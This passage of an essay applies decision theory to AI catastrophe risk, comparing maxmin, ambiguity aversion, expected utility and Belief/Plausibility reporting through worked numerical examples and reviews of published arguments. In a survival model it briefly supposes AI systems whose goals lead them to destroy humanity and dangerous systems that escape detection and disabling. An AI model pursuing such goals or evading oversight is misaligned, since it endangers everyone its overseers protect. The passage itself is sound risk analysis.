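A stricter rule, from the economist Truman Bewley, is to prefer one option to another only if it is better at every probability in the set. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) compares this rule with one it proposes, under which an option is preferable if both its best case and its worst case are better. Neither rule ranks deployment, which ranges from −7 to +11, against holding back, which stays at zero.

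The two rules can give different results for other choices. Suppose the alternative to deployment is an emergency programme that would lose 8 units in the 1% world and gain 4 in the 19% world. Deployment has the better best case (+11 against +4) and the better worst case (−7 against −8), so the rule of Bardier and colleagues ranks it higher. Bewley's rule does not rank the two, because the programme is better in the 19% world. The newer rule settles more choices, but it does so by comparing deployment in one world with the programme in the other.

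If someone has to decide anyway, she can average the best and worst cases, giving the worst a weight of α. Bardier and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, completing their rule leads to this formula. Deployment is then worth 11 − 18α, so she should deploy if α is below about 61%. An expected utility maximizer would change her mind at the same credence in the 19% world. But α is not a credence, because it applies to whichever world is worst for the option being evaluated. For the emergency programme, that is the 1% world.

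The boundaries of a set can also be as hard to justify as a single credence. If a maxmin company raises the top of its range from 19% to 25%, it counts the loss from running the risk as 25 units instead of 19, even if it considers 25% barely credible. In *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, Nau (1989) observes that someone who puts a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 would presumably be more confident in 0.55 to 0.85 and less confident in 0.65 to 0.75. He therefore attaches a confidence weight to each bound, which he interprets through bets with limited stakes.

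These weights can show how much a decision depends on the bounds, but a decision-maker can't use them to calculate an average because they are not second-order probabilities. Suppose a minister is fully confident that the risk is between 1% and 19% but only half confident that it is between 6% and 11%. If deployment is better throughout the narrower range but not throughout the wider one, her case for deployment is only as strong as her confidence in the narrower range.

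Rough weights can also make the rules agree. Suppose the minister can say only that her credence in the 19% world is at most a half. Deployment is then worth at least +2 at every credence in that range, so maxmin, Bewley's rule and expected utility all recommend it.

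## Does ambiguity aversion call for more precaution against AI catastrophe?

Under the smooth model, the company in the two-world example holds back from a deployment that an expected utility maximizer would choose. But ambiguity aversion makes some safeguards more valuable and others less, depending mainly on which world they work in, so a dislike of unknown odds is not always a reason to spend more on safety.

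### Where the safeguard works

Suppose again that a catastrophe loses 100 units and that φ(u) = −exp(−0.1u). Under the smooth model, the risk without a safeguard is as bad as a certain loss of 13.6 units. A safeguard that halves the risk in both worlds reduces this to 6.0, so it is worth 7.6 units, compared with 5 for an expected utility maximizer. The safeguard lowers the average loss and also narrows the gap between the expected losses in the two worlds, which makes it worth more to someone who dislikes that gap.

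A safeguard that removes the risk only in the 1% world also lowers the average loss, but it pushes the two worlds further apart:

| Safeguard | Expected utility | Smooth model | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk in both worlds | 5 | 7.6 | 9.5 |
| Halves the risk only in the 19% world | 4.75 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Lowers the risk by one percentage point in both worlds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Removes the risk only in the 1% world | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0 |

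When evaluating small changes, someone using the smooth model weights each world by her credence in it times the slope of φ there. The slope is about six times as large in the 19% world, so she acts like an expected utility maximizer whose credence in that world is 86% instead of 50%, and whose credence in catastrophe is therefore 16.4%.

An ambiguity-averse regulator should therefore pay less than an expected utility maximizer would for a monitoring system that works only in the 1% world. She should pay more for research on controlling AI systems that speed up AI research, because that would help in the 19% world.

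The size of the effect depends on how strongly she dislikes the spread. If the 0.1 in φ were 0.01, halving the risk in both worlds would be worth 5.3 units, and if it were 1, it would be worth 9.5. The effect also grows with the stakes. With the original φ and a catastrophe that loses 1,000 units, the same safeguard is worth 95 units, the same as under maxmin, whereas it would be worth 50 if she didn't mind the spread.

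### Limiting the damage or lowering the odds

*The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2012) uses the smooth model to compare two kinds of precaution. Self-insurance makes a loss smaller if it happens, and self-protection makes it less likely. A refuge where some people could survive an AI catastrophe would be self-insurance, and research on making AI systems safe is self-protection.

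Suppose a refuge would reduce the loss from 100 units to 90. It is worth 0.1 units in the 1% world and 1.9 in the 19% world, because people are more likely to need it there. The average is 1 unit, but the refuge is worth 1.6 units under the smooth model. Lowering the risk by one percentage point in both worlds is also worth 1 unit on average, but ambiguity aversion adds nothing to its value because the benefit is the same in each world.

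Alary and colleagues derive a general rule for such cases. Ambiguity aversion raises the optimal effort if extra effort helps more in the worlds where prospects are worse, and lowers it if extra effort helps more where prospects are better. Self-insurance against a loss meets the first condition when there are only two outcomes, such as catastrophe and no catastrophe. To get the same result with more outcomes, they assume that only one outcome's probability is ambiguous and that this outcome leaves people worse off than the others do on the whole.

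Ambiguity aversion can reduce spending on self-protection. Suppose someone with £100,000 would lose half of it in an accident, and an extra pound matters twice as much to her when she has half as much money. If the probability of the accident is 10%, she would pay about £630 to lower it by one percentage point. If ambiguity aversion makes her act as if the probability were 16%, she would pay only about £600 for the same reduction. The reduction benefits her as much as before, but she now gives more weight to the case in which the accident happens anyway, when she is poorer and the money she spent on prevention would matter more to her.

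This result holds if the effort removes the same number of percentage points of risk in every world and the loss leaves people in a state where money matters more to them. Ambiguity aversion reduces spending more if the effort removes fewer points in worlds where the risk is higher, because it then lowers the benefit as well as raising the cost. But a safeguard that lowers the risk by the same proportion in every world removes the most points where the risk is highest. Snow showed in 2011 that ambiguity aversion raises spending on this kind of self-protection when there are only two outcomes.

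The timing of the spending matters too. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* considers people who must make the effort before they learn what will happen, and finds plausible conditions under which ambiguity aversion raises both kinds of precaution. This seems closer to most spending on AI safety, because people give up the money before a catastrophe could make them poorer.

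### When money is useless after the catastrophe

If a catastrophe kills everyone, money will be of no use to anyone afterwards. Economists have studied a similar issue for individual deaths, using the value of a statistical life. This is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, divided by the size of the reduction. For example, if someone would pay £200 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, their value of a statistical life is £2 million.

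Treich (2010), in *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion*, shows that ambiguity aversion raises this value if extra money is worth more to people alive than dead. Ambiguity aversion works like a higher perceived risk of death. People become more willing to pay to reduce that risk because they may be "dead anyway", and money they had saved would then do them little good.

For a catastrophe that nobody survives, this reverses the result about self-protection, but the effect is small. If money is useless to the dead, the most someone will pay for a given small reduction in her risk is proportional to 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability of death she acts on. Raising p from 10% to 16.4% raises the payment by about 8%. The smooth model raised the value of halving the risk in both worlds by much more, 52%, because the safeguard removes more percentage points in the 19% world.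 At the risks that studies of statistical lives usually consider, the payment changes even less. Doubling a risk of 1 in 10,000 raises it by about 0.01%.

Treich also gives a numerical example suggesting that ambiguity aversion can't justify the large premium that environmental policy seems to place on preventing risks with unclear odds. An earlier version of the paper, *The Value of a Statistical Life under Ambiguity Aversion* (2008), concludes that ambiguity aversion should usually have a modest effect on the prevention of such risks. A government that wants to spend several times as much on AI safety as the expected loss would justify can't easily defend the extra spending by ambiguity aversion alone. It would have to either show that its safeguards work best where the risk is highest or be very strongly averse to ambiguity.

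More ambiguity about a risk doesn't always lead someone who dislikes ambiguity to spend more on reducing that risk. *The Value of a Statistical Life Under Changes in Ambiguity* finds that ambiguity aversion alone does not ensure that people value a statistical life more highly when the risk seems more ambiguous to them. The result also depends on ambiguity prudence, which is roughly whether a person dislikes ambiguity more when her prospects are already poor.

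People who face several risks may nevertheless have reason to favour precautions against the most ambiguous one. Alary and colleagues consider someone with 3 units of wealth who might lose nothing, 1 unit or 2 units. She thinks two sets of probabilities are equally likely to be correct. In the first, she has a 50% chance of losing nothing and a 50% chance of losing 1 unit. In the second, she has a 25% chance of losing nothing, a 25% chance of losing 1 unit and a 50% chance of losing 2 units. Insurance costs 20% more than the expected payout.

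With the strong ambiguity aversion they assume, she buys cover that pays about 0.41 units for the smaller loss and 1.63 for the larger. Not counting the premium, she would have 2.41 units after the smaller loss and 2.63 after the larger, so the larger loss would leave her richer. An expected utility maximizer would never choose this, because she would want the insurance money to go where she is poorest. The ambiguity-averse person accepts it because the larger loss is possible only under the worse description, so insuring against it makes her prospects under the two descriptions more similar.

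### Doubts about the safeguard itself

The examples so far have assumed that the risk is uncertain but the effect of each safeguard in each world is known. With AI, people may be just as unsure whether a safeguard works. Suppose the risk is known to be 10%, and a safety programme will lower it by either 1 or 9 percentage points, with equal probability. It lowers the risk by 5 points on average, as halving the risk in both worlds did, so it is worth 5 units to an expected utility maximizer. Under the smooth model it is worth only 4.2, because it replaces a known risk with one that could be 1% or 9%.

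A programme could also make things worse. A pause might give researchers time to make AI systems safe, but it might also let a less careful rival take the lead. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause might also expose people to dangerous systems for longer, as in Gan's scenario.

Suppose a pause is equally likely to halve the risk or to raise it by 30%, whichever of the two worlds is actual. On average, it lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, so it is worth 1 unit to an expected utility maximizer. There are now four possibilities to consider:

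| | Risk in the 1% world | Risk in the 19% world |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1% | 19% |
| The pause helps | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| The pause backfires | 1.3% | 24.7% |

Under the smooth model, the pause is worth −0.6 units, so she should reject it. Under maxmin it is worth −5.7, because the worst possible risk rises from 19% to 24.7%. An expected utility maximizer should support the pause if she thinks it has at least a 37.5% chance of helping. Under the smooth model, that threshold rises to about 55%. Someone using maxmin would reject the pause however likely it was to help, as long as she took seriously the chance that it would backfire in the 19% world.

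This matters for the argument that people should pause AI development because they don't know how dangerous it is. They may not know how dangerous a pause is either, and a rule that penalizes unknown odds applies to both. The value of a pause also depends heavily on where it would backfire. If a pause halves the risk in the 19% world but triples it in the 1% world, it is worth 6.8 units in the smooth model, well above its expected value of 3.75. Even after tripling, the risk in the safer world is only 3%.

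### The state of the world or one's own difference

An ambiguity-averse person may dislike ambiguity about how the world will turn out, or about how much good she herself will do. These attitudes can favour opposite choices.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that a philanthropist can expect to do more good by funding AI safety than by funding bednets to prevent malaria. They respond to the objection that someone who dislikes ambiguity should choose the bednets, because researchers have good evidence about what bednets achieve, while the effects of AI safety work are largely guesswork.

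They first reply that the objection assumes the donor dislikes ambiguity about the difference she makes. They think it is more appropriate for an altruist to care about ambiguity in the state of the world. The risk of extinction is already very ambiguous, and they see no reason to think that trying to reduce it makes the world's prospects more ambiguous.

The safeguard that halves the risk in both worlds prevents an expected loss of 0.5 units in the 1% world and 9.5 in the 19% world. A donor who applies φ to the state of the world values it at 7.6 units. A second donor, who applies the same φ to the difference she makes, values it at only 4.0, because she might achieve as little as 0.5. If a medical programme were certain to do 4.5 units of good for the same money, the second donor would choose it, while the first donor and an expected utility maximizer would choose the safeguard.

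The reply is less convincing if a safeguard could backfire. The pause that might raise the risk by 30% is worth −0.6 units to the donor who cares about the state of the world and −0.3 to the one who cares about the difference she makes, so both should reject it. Greaves and MacAskill argue that it would be "overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than counterproductivity". If the possible benefit and harm were of similar size, that would be enough for an expected utility maximizer to support the work. But an ambiguity-averse donor also needs to know how likely the work is to backfire and whether it would do so in the worst worlds.

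They also reply that ambiguity aversion is irrational. They describe this view as fairly widespread but note that some philosophers argue the opposite. Their first reply matters only to people who still think unknown odds deserve a penalty.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, examine whether a benevolent person could be averse to ambiguity about the difference she makes. In one of their examples, a person can improve a nation's welfare after an election if she has built a relationship with the winning party. If she dislikes ambiguity about the difference she makes, she has reason to court both parties, but if she dislikes ambiguity about the state of the world, she should concentrate on the party whose victory would lead to the worse future.

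A funder of AI safety faces a similar choice. Suppose she can lower the risk by one percentage point in either world, or by half a point in each:

| Where she spends the money | Expected utility | Averse to ambiguity about the world | Averse to ambiguity about her own difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the 19% world | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Half in each world | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only in the 1% world | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

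Ambiguity aversion gives her a strong reason to prepare for the case where the probability of catastrophe is 19% if she applies it to how the world turns out, but a slight reason to divide the money if she applies it to the difference she makes.

Greaves and colleagues object that when several people each care about the difference they make themselves, they can together do less good than they could have. In their example, two donors each bet on a ball drawn from one of two urns. One donor wins if the ball from her urn is black, and the other wins if the ball from hers is red. The first urn holds equal numbers of black and red balls, and a winning bet on it saves 10 lives. Nobody knows the proportions in the second urn, but a winning bet on it does as much good as saving 10.5 lives.

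Suppose each donor thinks the chance of black in the second urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. In the worst case, a bet on that urn saves an expected 4.2 lives, compared with 5 for a bet on the first urn, so donors who judge bets by their worst case both choose the first. But if both had chosen the second, exactly one of them would have won, and together they would have been certain to save 10.5 lives. Two foundations could make the same mistake with rival approaches to AI safety if they knew that exactly one approach would work but not which one. Each might turn down its own approach as too uncertain, although funding both would guarantee success.

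If the donors disliked ambiguity only about the total number of lives saved, each would have good reason to choose the second urn once the other had done so. Greaves and colleagues conclude from such examples that caring about the difference one makes oneself is in tension with benevolence. They suggest that people who still care about it may want their own lives to be more meaningful. They don't claim that caring about it is always morally wrong, and their case against aversion to ambiguity is weaker than their case against aversion to risk. Someone averse to risk in the difference she makes may choose an option that lowers the world's chance of a very good outcome without improving its prospects in any other way. They find that aversion to ambiguity need not lead to such a choice.

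A person who cares about the difference she makes also has to say what would happen if she did nothing. *Better difference-making views*, a post by someone sympathetic to this kind of caution, objects that it gives special status to a default option. Such caution may also lead to inaction in general, since almost anything one does could backfire.

In AI policy, the default can be hard to identify. Suppose a regulator dislikes ambiguity about the difference she makes and is considering the deployment worth +11 units in the 1% world and −7 in the 19% world. If companies need her permission to deploy, allowing the deployment would make a difference of +11 or −7, which she values at −1.6, so she refuses. If companies can deploy unless she intervenes, blocking them would make a difference of −11 or +7, which she values at −5.6, so she lets them deploy. A regulator who dislikes ambiguity about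 the state of the world would stop the deployment in both cases.

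## Can an estimate be too uncertain to guide policy?

Some people who think no estimate of AI risk is good enough to base a decision on conclude that governments can ignore the risk, and others conclude that almost any precaution makes sense. Both conclusions also require a claim about the expected credence, the consequences of acting or not acting, or the right decision rule.

### Ignorance as a reason to go ahead

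The economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody can predict the longer-term effects of a radical new technology (*Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution). He says nobody foresaw the printing press's good or bad effects, and he would still choose to have it. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI and considers every specific scenario unlikely, including extinction. He also suspects that people who argue about the future for long enough become too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than how a transformed society would hold together. He concludes that we should "take the plunge" with AI.

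Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, things will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, we would have no idea what to expect, but that would not reassure us.

Alexander considers three ways to complete Cowen's argument and objects to each. The first is to start from a low base rate, since none of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone. But he could equally start from the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species arose from an earlier one, and say that the new species wiped out the old one every time. The second is to count extinction as only one of a hundred ways AI could turn out. By that method, he could make the starship seem safer by inventing more harmless reasons for its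 visit, such as buying uranium or seeking converts. The third is to treat the risk as zero until someone proves otherwise. He compares this with doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

All three are attempts to justify a low credence, which ignorance alone can't do. Alexander's rule for total ignorance is to assign 50%, but as with counting scenarios, the answer depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. His estimate of a 33% chance of extinction from AI doesn't depend on this rule, and he reached it after thinking about the question at length.

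Cowen also has a better argument, which Alexander's three reconstructions leave out. He thinks the stability that most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so "ongoing stasis" isn't an option. He expects immense benefits from AI, including help with other existential risks, and fears that waiting would give China the lead. He also supports alignment work and has funded some.

These are claims about what we would lose by holding back. In the deployment example, holding back is worth zero. Suppose instead that it would leave a 5% risk of another, equally bad catastrophe that the AI system would prevent. Holding back would then be worth −5 units, and the decision threshold would rise from 12% to 17%. This could justify deployment, but only for someone who can roughly estimate both risks. If nobody can predict the effects of AI, it is hard to see how anyone could predict the effects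 of doing without it.

### Ignorance as a reason for precaution

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify precautions either, because an argument for them also needs a threshold for how probable the risk must be. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that credible near-term risks of human disempowerment or extinction warrant urgent research and precautions. It explicitly counts a risk as credible if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, we will develop technology we can't be confident of surviving.

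That premise is modest, but it isn't enough to determine how much precaution to take. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such technology and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, so the overall risk is 0.1%. A safeguard that halves this risk is worth 0.05 units if a catastrophe would destroy 100 units of value, and 50 units if it would destroy 100,000. The post acknowledges in a footnote that there is a lot of room for disagreement about what form the response should take.

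Treating extinction as infinitely bad may not let us avoid estimating its probability. Any chance of extinction would outweigh every ordinary loss, but a pause might also have some tiny chance of causing extinction, perhaps by helping a reckless rival. Pausing and not pausing would then both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so we couldn't use expected utility to choose between them.

A precautionary principle needs a probability too, even if only a rough one. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses a version that rules out policies with "a suitable likelihood of a very serious harm". In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss her point that this principle handles gradual dangers badly, because each development in AI may raise the risk only slightly. If each of a hundred new systems carried a 0.1% risk, a regulator who judged them one at a time might allow them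 all, even though the combined risk would be about 9.5%.

### Does a government need better reasons than a forecaster?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using these estimates in public policy, whichever conclusion the estimates support. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI.

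A forecaster can estimate a probability from past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. She can also use a well-supported theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance. Without either, she can only offer her own judgment. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters was 0.38%.

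Even a good track record is little evidence that a forecaster can estimate the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% sure of telling them apart by their scores, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

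Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that make these forecasts. Forecasters can also receive an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, so someone with a wide range of possible estimates has a reason to choose a figure towards the top. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scoring rules reward people for reporting the mean of their range, although the median may be closer to what we think of as their true belief. But a decision-maker facing a single choice needs the mean, so the incentive is helpful here.

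Their central objection is that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", since doing so would be illegitimate. Suppose a regulator puts the risk at 10% and wants companies to adopt a safeguard that halves it and costs 4 units. By her estimate the safeguard is worth 5 units, more than it costs. By the superforecasters' median, it is worth only 0.19 units. If the regulator forbids companies to release open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, she has to justify the ban to the people who would have benefited from them, and her best guess about the risk is a weak justification.

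This doesn't show that her best guess is wrong, or that she should act on a different one in her own life. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A company could reasonably delay a system because its managers put the risk at 10%, even if a government couldn't use the same figure to force everyone else to delay. A regulator can also count lost legitimacy as a cost. If imposing the safeguard would lose 2 units of public trust, its full cost would be 6 units, and she should reject it even though her credence hasn't changed.

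Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". To meet this strict rule, the safeguard would need at least 4 units of other benefits, such as better protection against ordinary cyberattacks. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% would reject many worthwhile safeguards by following the rule. A commenter on the essay asks why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

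The same reader points out that Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast about an unprecedented situation when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They anticipate this objection and answer that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable default when only the people being restricted have something to lose. But people who might die in a catastrophe can also ask for a justification, and they could reasonably reject a company's assurance that the risk is only 1%.

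*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that everyone in the debate relies on some implicit estimate and that numbers make disagreements easier to examine. It gives the example of someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million but would raise this to one in a thousand after a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, which she thinks has a 1% chance of happening. These numbers are inconsistent, because the 1% chance of such an attack contributes one in 100,000 to her overall risk, ten times her stated total. The error supports the reply's main point, since nobody could have found it if she had only called the risk "negligible" and said an attack would worry her.

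The reply also cites Metaculus forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. The example is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, because they accept that forecasters have shown skill in geopolitics.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, they later proposed that governments instead make reducing uncertainty a leading aim of policy and use resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm, as their main approach to catastrophic risks. They defend this approach again in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), which also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Such investment is easier to justify to sceptics because it restricts fewer people. A government would still need some idea of the risks to decide how much to spend.

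### Survival stories that nobody has thought of

Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates lack support. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, goes further, claiming that there may be no number or range to estimate. He is responding to a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who list four ways humanity could survive AI. Technical barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people could ban such systems, the systems could have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or we could detect and disable the dangerous ones. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

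The list of ways to survive may be incomplete, so one could add a catch-all for the rest. If the catch-all also has a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls to about 3.1%. But if it turned out to contain four separate survival stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk would be 0.39%. Grossi concludes that we have no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a probability or even a range. We can therefore state the probability of doom only for an assumed value of the catch-all.

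Cappelen and colleagues answered a similar objection from the philosopher Leonard Dung by treating their figure as an upper bound. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might not, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list may omit something, but probably nothing important. However, we know far more about why people miss parties than about how a species might survive superhuman AI, so their model is more likely to omit something important. Their figure is also an upper bound only on the risk the model covers. They acknowledge that a race to build AI could cause a nuclear war before anyone built an extremely powerful system.

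Second-order probabilities can represent the catch-all even if we can't say what is in it. Suppose someone thinks the catch-all is equally likely to contain zero, one or four survival stories. The corresponding risks are 6.25%, 3.1% and 0.39%, which average 3.3%. Discovering four stories would lower her estimate a lot, but she can still have a credence now. She may not even need the average. All three figures are below 12%, so on these assumptions the company in the deployment example should go ahead whichever is right.

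The weights are harder to defend, though we have a little evidence about them. Dung has proposed another story, in which many superhuman AI systems exist and the well-behaved ones restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues were happy to add it to their list. If critics keep finding stories as good as this one, we should suspect that many more are missing.

The catch-all is a more serious problem for decisions that can wait. To learn from a test, we need to know how likely each result would be under each possibility. Nobody can say what a safety test would show if humanity were going to survive for a reason no one has imagined. A person can include that possibility in an average now without knowing how to revise its probability after the test.

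Grossi also points out that we may not know what our own actions will do. Attempting to ban powerful AI, for example, could leave safety researchers less prepared if the ban failed. In the four-part model, suppose the attempt raises the ban's chance of success from 50% to 60% but lowers the chances for alignment and oversight from 50% to 40% each. The risk of catastrophe rises from 6.25% to 7.2%. If the ban's chance of success rises to 70% instead, the risk falls to 5.4%. Not knowing whether 60% or 70% is right doesn't favour either attempting a ban or not attempting one.

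### What should a forecaster report?

Gregory Lewis argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that a forecaster who is very unsure of her estimate should still give the exact figure and say how far it might move, as in "a 12% chance of famine, but with another five hours' work I'd expect to move by 6%". He argues that rounding the estimate or replacing it with a word such as "unlikely" throws information away.

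Lewis cites research in which rounding forecasts to the nearest 10% made superforecasters measurably less accurate. For other forecasters, the loss was statistically clear only with coarser rounding, into seven groups. He thinks finer rounding also makes these forecasters less accurate, but by too little for the studies to detect. Rounding can change a decision near a threshold. If an adviser believes the risk is 13% but reports "about 10%", the company would deploy a system with an expected value of −1 unit at 13% risk.

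A minister who receives the exact figure can use expected utility to choose immediately. She can use the estimate's resilience to judge whether waiting might be worthwhile, but knowing only the average movement isn't enough. Suppose two studies would each move an estimate of 10% by 1.8 percentage points on average. The first, like the 60% accurate test described earlier, could never push the estimate past the 12% threshold, so it is worthless to the company. The second has a 5% chance of raising the estimate to 28% and would otherwise lower it to about 9.1%. It is worth 0.8 units because the company would not deploy if the estimate rose to 28%. A forecaster should therefore describe the estimates she might move to and what evidence would move her.

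In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a CSET brief, Andrew Lohn proposes reporting Belief and Plausibility instead of a single probability, because he thinks probability suits randomness better than ignorance. In his die example, one side has a star, two are blank and three are hidden. The Belief in a star is 1/6, which counts only the visible star, and the Plausibility is 4/6, which also counts the hidden sides because they could have stars. Someone who assumes the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3.

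If a ticket costs $30 and pays $100 for a star, someone using the probability of 1/3 should buy it. A cautious buyer who uses the Belief values the ticket at $17 and refuses, while a buyer who uses the Plausibility values it at $67 and accepts. The two measures describe the evidence well, but they don't determine which buyer is right.

Lohn suggests that experts divide their confidence among catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. The probability of catastrophe is then the first figure divided by the sum of the first two. An expert who answers 25%, 75% and 0% and one who answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6% both give a probability of 25%, although the second admits to knowing almost nothing. A policymaker would therefore want to see the figure for ignorance as well as the probability.

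But the formula doesn't account for how much weight the expert's ignorance should get. Suppose an expert assigns 1% to catastrophe, 9% to no catastrophe and 90% to "don't know". The formula gives a 10% probability of catastrophe, so the company should deploy. If the company instead splits the 90% evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the probability is 46%, and deployment is worth −34 units.

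Combining experts' estimates raises the same difficulty. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. If the remaining percentages represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If the remaining percentages represent confidence that catastrophe won't happen, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls these varied and sometimes strange results an important shortcoming, but hopes the two extra questions will lead experts to explain their uncertainty.

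He also expects that high levels of ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action". This would again treat ignorance as a reason for precaution. A claim we know nothing about has a Plausibility of 100%, whether the claim is "AI will cause a catastrophe" or "a pause will cause a catastrophe".

| What the expert reports | What it tells a decision-maker | What she needs in order to choose |
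|---|---|---|
| "10%" | The value of acting now | Expected utility |
| "10%, and a year's study would take me to 1% or 19%, equally likely" | The value of acting now and of waiting for the study | Expected utility |
| "Belief 1%, Plausibility 19%" | How much evidence there is on each side | Weights for the ignorance, or a rule for sets of credences such as maxmin |

### How audiences react

Experts sometimes hide their uncertainty because they fear that the public will trust them less if they admit it. AI Impacts' *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* summarizes five surveys by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020), with 5,780 participants in Britain. Participants read a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only the number, some also saw a numerical range, and others read a statement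 that the number was uncertain.

The range made people trust the number slightly less but had no significant effect on their trust in its source. The verbal statement reduced trust in the number more, and also slightly reduced trust in the source. People's political views affected how much they trusted the numbers, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. In the fifth survey, which used versions of a real BBC News article, the effects on trust were smaller and none was significant.

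These results favour giving a range over adding "but this is very uncertain". It is unclear how well they apply to AI risk, because the surveys used measured statistics rather than personal probabilities. Most people know roughly what it means for an unemployment figure to be slightly off, whereas a range for p(doom) could mean several things. In addition, the surveys measured trust, not whether people made better decisions.

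A precise figure can still leave people unsure how worried to be. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her p(doom) of 15% techno-optimistic, although they would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower. They would prefer experts to describe their fears without numbers. But people also interpret words differently. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* describes an exercise in which 23 NATO officers gave very different probabilities for the same everyday phrases. Khan's listeners disagreed about whether 15% was high, but they at least knew her estimate.
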